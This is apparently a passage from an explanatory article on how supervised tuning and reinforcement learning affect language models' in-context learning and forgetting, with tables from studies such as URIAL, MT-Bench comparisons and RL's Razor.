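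They studied a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that they could analyse exactly. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a linear rule, y = θx plus noise, followed by a new x. In pretraining, the rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Without examples, it predicts zero, the average output over all possible rules. They then tuned the model on one fixed rule, θ₀, with no examples in the prompt.

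If tuning may change all the weights, one solution with the lowest possible zero-shot error makes this prediction from n examples:

```
[ (θ₀x₁ + y₁) + ... + (θ₀xₙ + yₙ) + θ₀x ] / (n + 1)
```

With no examples, the model outputs θ₀x, the right answer. It has stored the rule in its value weights and weighs every position equally. Equal weighting does no harm in training, where the prompt has only one position. But when the prompt includes examples, the model averages its answer with numbers from unrelated inputs.

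Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the new input is 3, so the answer should be 6. The examples are (−1, −2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), all of which follow the rule. The formulas give these predictions, if the inputs have a variance of 2 and the free parameter in each tuned solution is 1:

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 4.5 |
| All weights tuned | 6 | 1.5 |
| Only value weights tuned | 5.4 | 6.75 |
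| Correct answer | 6 | 6 |

Tuning all the weights produces a strict trade-off between performance without examples and performance with them, even on the rule the model was tuned on. Freezing the query and key weights largely avoids this trade-off, because the model can still compare the new input with the examples. Its predictions overshoot slightly, because it gets the whole rule from the examples and part of it again from its weights.

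Average errors show the same pattern. The next table applies the paper's formulas to five input variables, noise with a variance of 0.1, and a rule scaled so that θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ = 1, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. No method can get an average error below 0.10, because of the noise. The few-shot columns give the error in the limit of infinitely many examples. The opposite rule is −θ₀.

| Training after pretraining | Zero-shot error | Few-shot error, tuned rule | Few-shot error, opposite rule |
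|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All weights, prompts without examples | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value weights, prompts without examples | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value weights, prompts with and without examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Adding few-shot prompts to the tuning data removes the remaining few-shot error on the tuned rule but increases few-shot error on the opposite rule. As with RTE, tuning on demonstrations from a single task mainly helps with that task.

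Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tuned it on 1,000 humanities questions with worked reasoning and tested it on MMLU. Training small added weights for queries, keys and values raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities by 5.7 points, from 63.6% to 69.3%, and lowered accuracy with seven examples by 4.1 points, from 70.1% to 66.1%. When they trained only the added weights for values, zero-shot accuracy rose by 6.6 points and accuracy with seven examples fell by 2.4.

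Both versions show a strict trade-off, although the second loses less. The differences are small for a test of 1,000 questions in four categories. If the categories were equal in size, the few-shot losses amount to about ten questions for the first version and six for the second. The team also chose the training settings that gave the best zero-shot score on humanities, which favours the zero-shot side of the trade-off. On science and technology questions, the value-only version lost 0.4 points with examples but 5.5 without them, so restricting the training did not protect zero-shot performance there.

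Lee and colleagues describe the language-model results as illustrative. Their theory omits most of a real transformer, including its many layers, and covers only tuning on one rule until the error is as low as possible. Post-training covers thousands of kinds of request and usually includes some prompts with examples, and training on those prompts would penalise a model for giving every position equal weight. They prove that a trade-off can arise inside attention without any change in the form of the answers, but they don't show that this happens in chat models.

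### Supplying what the examples used to supply

Tuning can also make examples less useful without damaging the model. Examples mainly show how an assistant answers, and tuning may already have taught the model that.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in individual token choices. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the other positions held words that set the style, such as "However", "Thank" or "sorry". Facts in the answers were mostly in positions where the two models agreed.

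These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had begun. A base model can finish an answer that opens with "Thank you for asking! The", but it might never have opened that way itself. If 8% of tokens differ, that is eight in a 100-token answer, and a single "cannot" among them can reverse the answer's meaning. Two models can also rank the same token first but give very different probabilities to the others, and Spectrum Tuning found the most damage in those probabilities.

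The researchers then tried to replace tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples before each request. The examples show polite, well-organised answers to unrelated questions. They report that, on 1,000 requests from nine datasets, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version and Llama 2 70B's chat version, which had gone through RLHF.

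Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established test in which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10. Each conversation has an opening request and a follow-up. The table shows five of their nine pairs, with the base model's score first:

| Base with URIAL / tuned | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
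|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The tuned model had the higher average in all nine pairs. It led by about 0.8 points on the first answer and 2.0 on the follow-up. URIAL scored higher on the first answer only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which were also in the original study.

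Part of the gap on follow-up questions arose because URIAL's examples contain none. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned version still scored higher, at 7.73. Adding many more examples did not close the gap either, because scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

URIAL always picks the most probable next token and penalises repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first answer, against 6.99 with the URIAL prompt and 8.06 after tuning. Surprisingly, much of the improvement that seemed to come from the three examples came from these settings. The tuned model did about equally well with any of the settings tested, so a tester who uses settings that don't suit the base model could greatly exaggerate how much tuning improves zero-shot performance.

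Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples. Giving the base Llama 3.1 8B three answers without their questions worked almost as well as giving it the full examples (6.83 against 6.95), which suggests that the model mostly learned style from them. But when each answer followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69, below the model's 6.25 without any examples. With six mismatched examples, the score fell to 2.13. The model was evidently also learning how an answer should relate to its question.

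The results are compatible with both teams' main points. A prompt can bring out much of an assistant's behaviour in a base model, so some of the zero-shot improvement from tuning is ability the model already had. Examples have not reproduced everything that tuning adds, particularly in longer conversations. Neither study gives the tuned models task examples, so this work can explain why the gain from examples would shrink after tuning, but not why a few-shot score would fall.

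### Supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and forgetting

If post-training does cause a loss, one stage may be more likely to cause it than another. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested its existing abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval.

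For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results from each method. Both methods produced similar gains on the new task, but GRPO left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised tuning reduced them substantially, most of all in mathematics.

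Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from what the model already tends to write. They tested this with a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the network gives a probability of 30% to "4", 10% to "8" and 60% to odd digits. Rewarding every even digit scales up the two correct options in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the old probabilities is then ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the training labels were always "8", the network would be just as accurate, but it would have to move to 100% on "8", a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3.

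In this small network, the divergence on the new task predicted how much of an older task the network forgot, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58. Lambert quotes 0.96 when describing the general finding, but R² was 0.71 in the language models.

In the digit experiment, supervised tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. On the chemistry questions, a method that imitated only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised tuning. The source of the training text therefore mattered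 more than whether the method used wrong answers.

These experiments measured forgetting in general and did not vary the number of examples in the prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context learning directly by giving Qwen3-8B up to 49 points on a random curve and asking for the value at a new point. The curves came from Gaussian processes, statistical models that generate random functions of a chosen smoothness. The researchers then trained small sets of added weights on smooth curves, once with supervised tuning and once with GRPO, which rewarded predictions close to the true value.

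Both methods reduced the model's error on new test curves, bringing it closer to the error of a statistical method that knew how the curves had been generated. Post-training can therefore improve in-context learning when examples are an essential part of the training prompts. This is consistent with the results of symbol tuning with arbitrary labels.

Supervised tuning and GRPO had different effects on predictions for rough curves, which neither method used in training. Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the model's predictions would be under different assumptions about smoothness. After supervised tuning, its predictions for rough curves tended to become less probable, which suggests that tuning had biased it towards smooth curves even when the curves were rough. After GRPO, its predictions became more probable for both kinds of curve. The team claims only "some evidence" that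 GRPO generalises better, and warns that the measure tends to favour assumptions of roughness whatever the model predicts.

### Does this apply to RLHF?

These results seem to suggest that supervised tuning is more likely than reinforcement learning to hurt few-shot performance, but most of InstructGPT's few-shot drop on written tasks at 175B appeared after reinforcement learning. Differences between the two kinds of reinforcement learning could explain the conflict.

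In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the reward could only be zero or one. Once a model answers correctly every time, its reward cannot rise any further, and they prove that under certain conditions it ends up at the successful solution closest to where it began. In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising as responses become longer, more polite or more elaborate. Training on its own responses does not keep a model close to its starting point if every round rewards a further step in the same direction. Repeated training on its own best responses reduced OpenLLaMA-3B's reading and translation scores, although Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a single round should do fairly little harm.

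Divergence on the training prompts is also an incomplete measure of the damage, since even a much stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the reading scores in OpenAI's experiments. In the experiments with Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct, the new tasks and the older benchmarks may have been similar enough for scores on one to predict scores on the other.

That model had already been through post-training, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had in Lee and colleagues' test. A base model going through its first round of tuning has to change much more, and may lose different abilities. The experiments also trained models on one narrow task at a time, with correct answers or measurable errors, whereas people's preferences cover every kind of request and often concern style. On present evidence, whether tuning is supervised or uses reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of a loss of in-context learning. The training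 prompts, the source of the responses and the reward seem to matter more.
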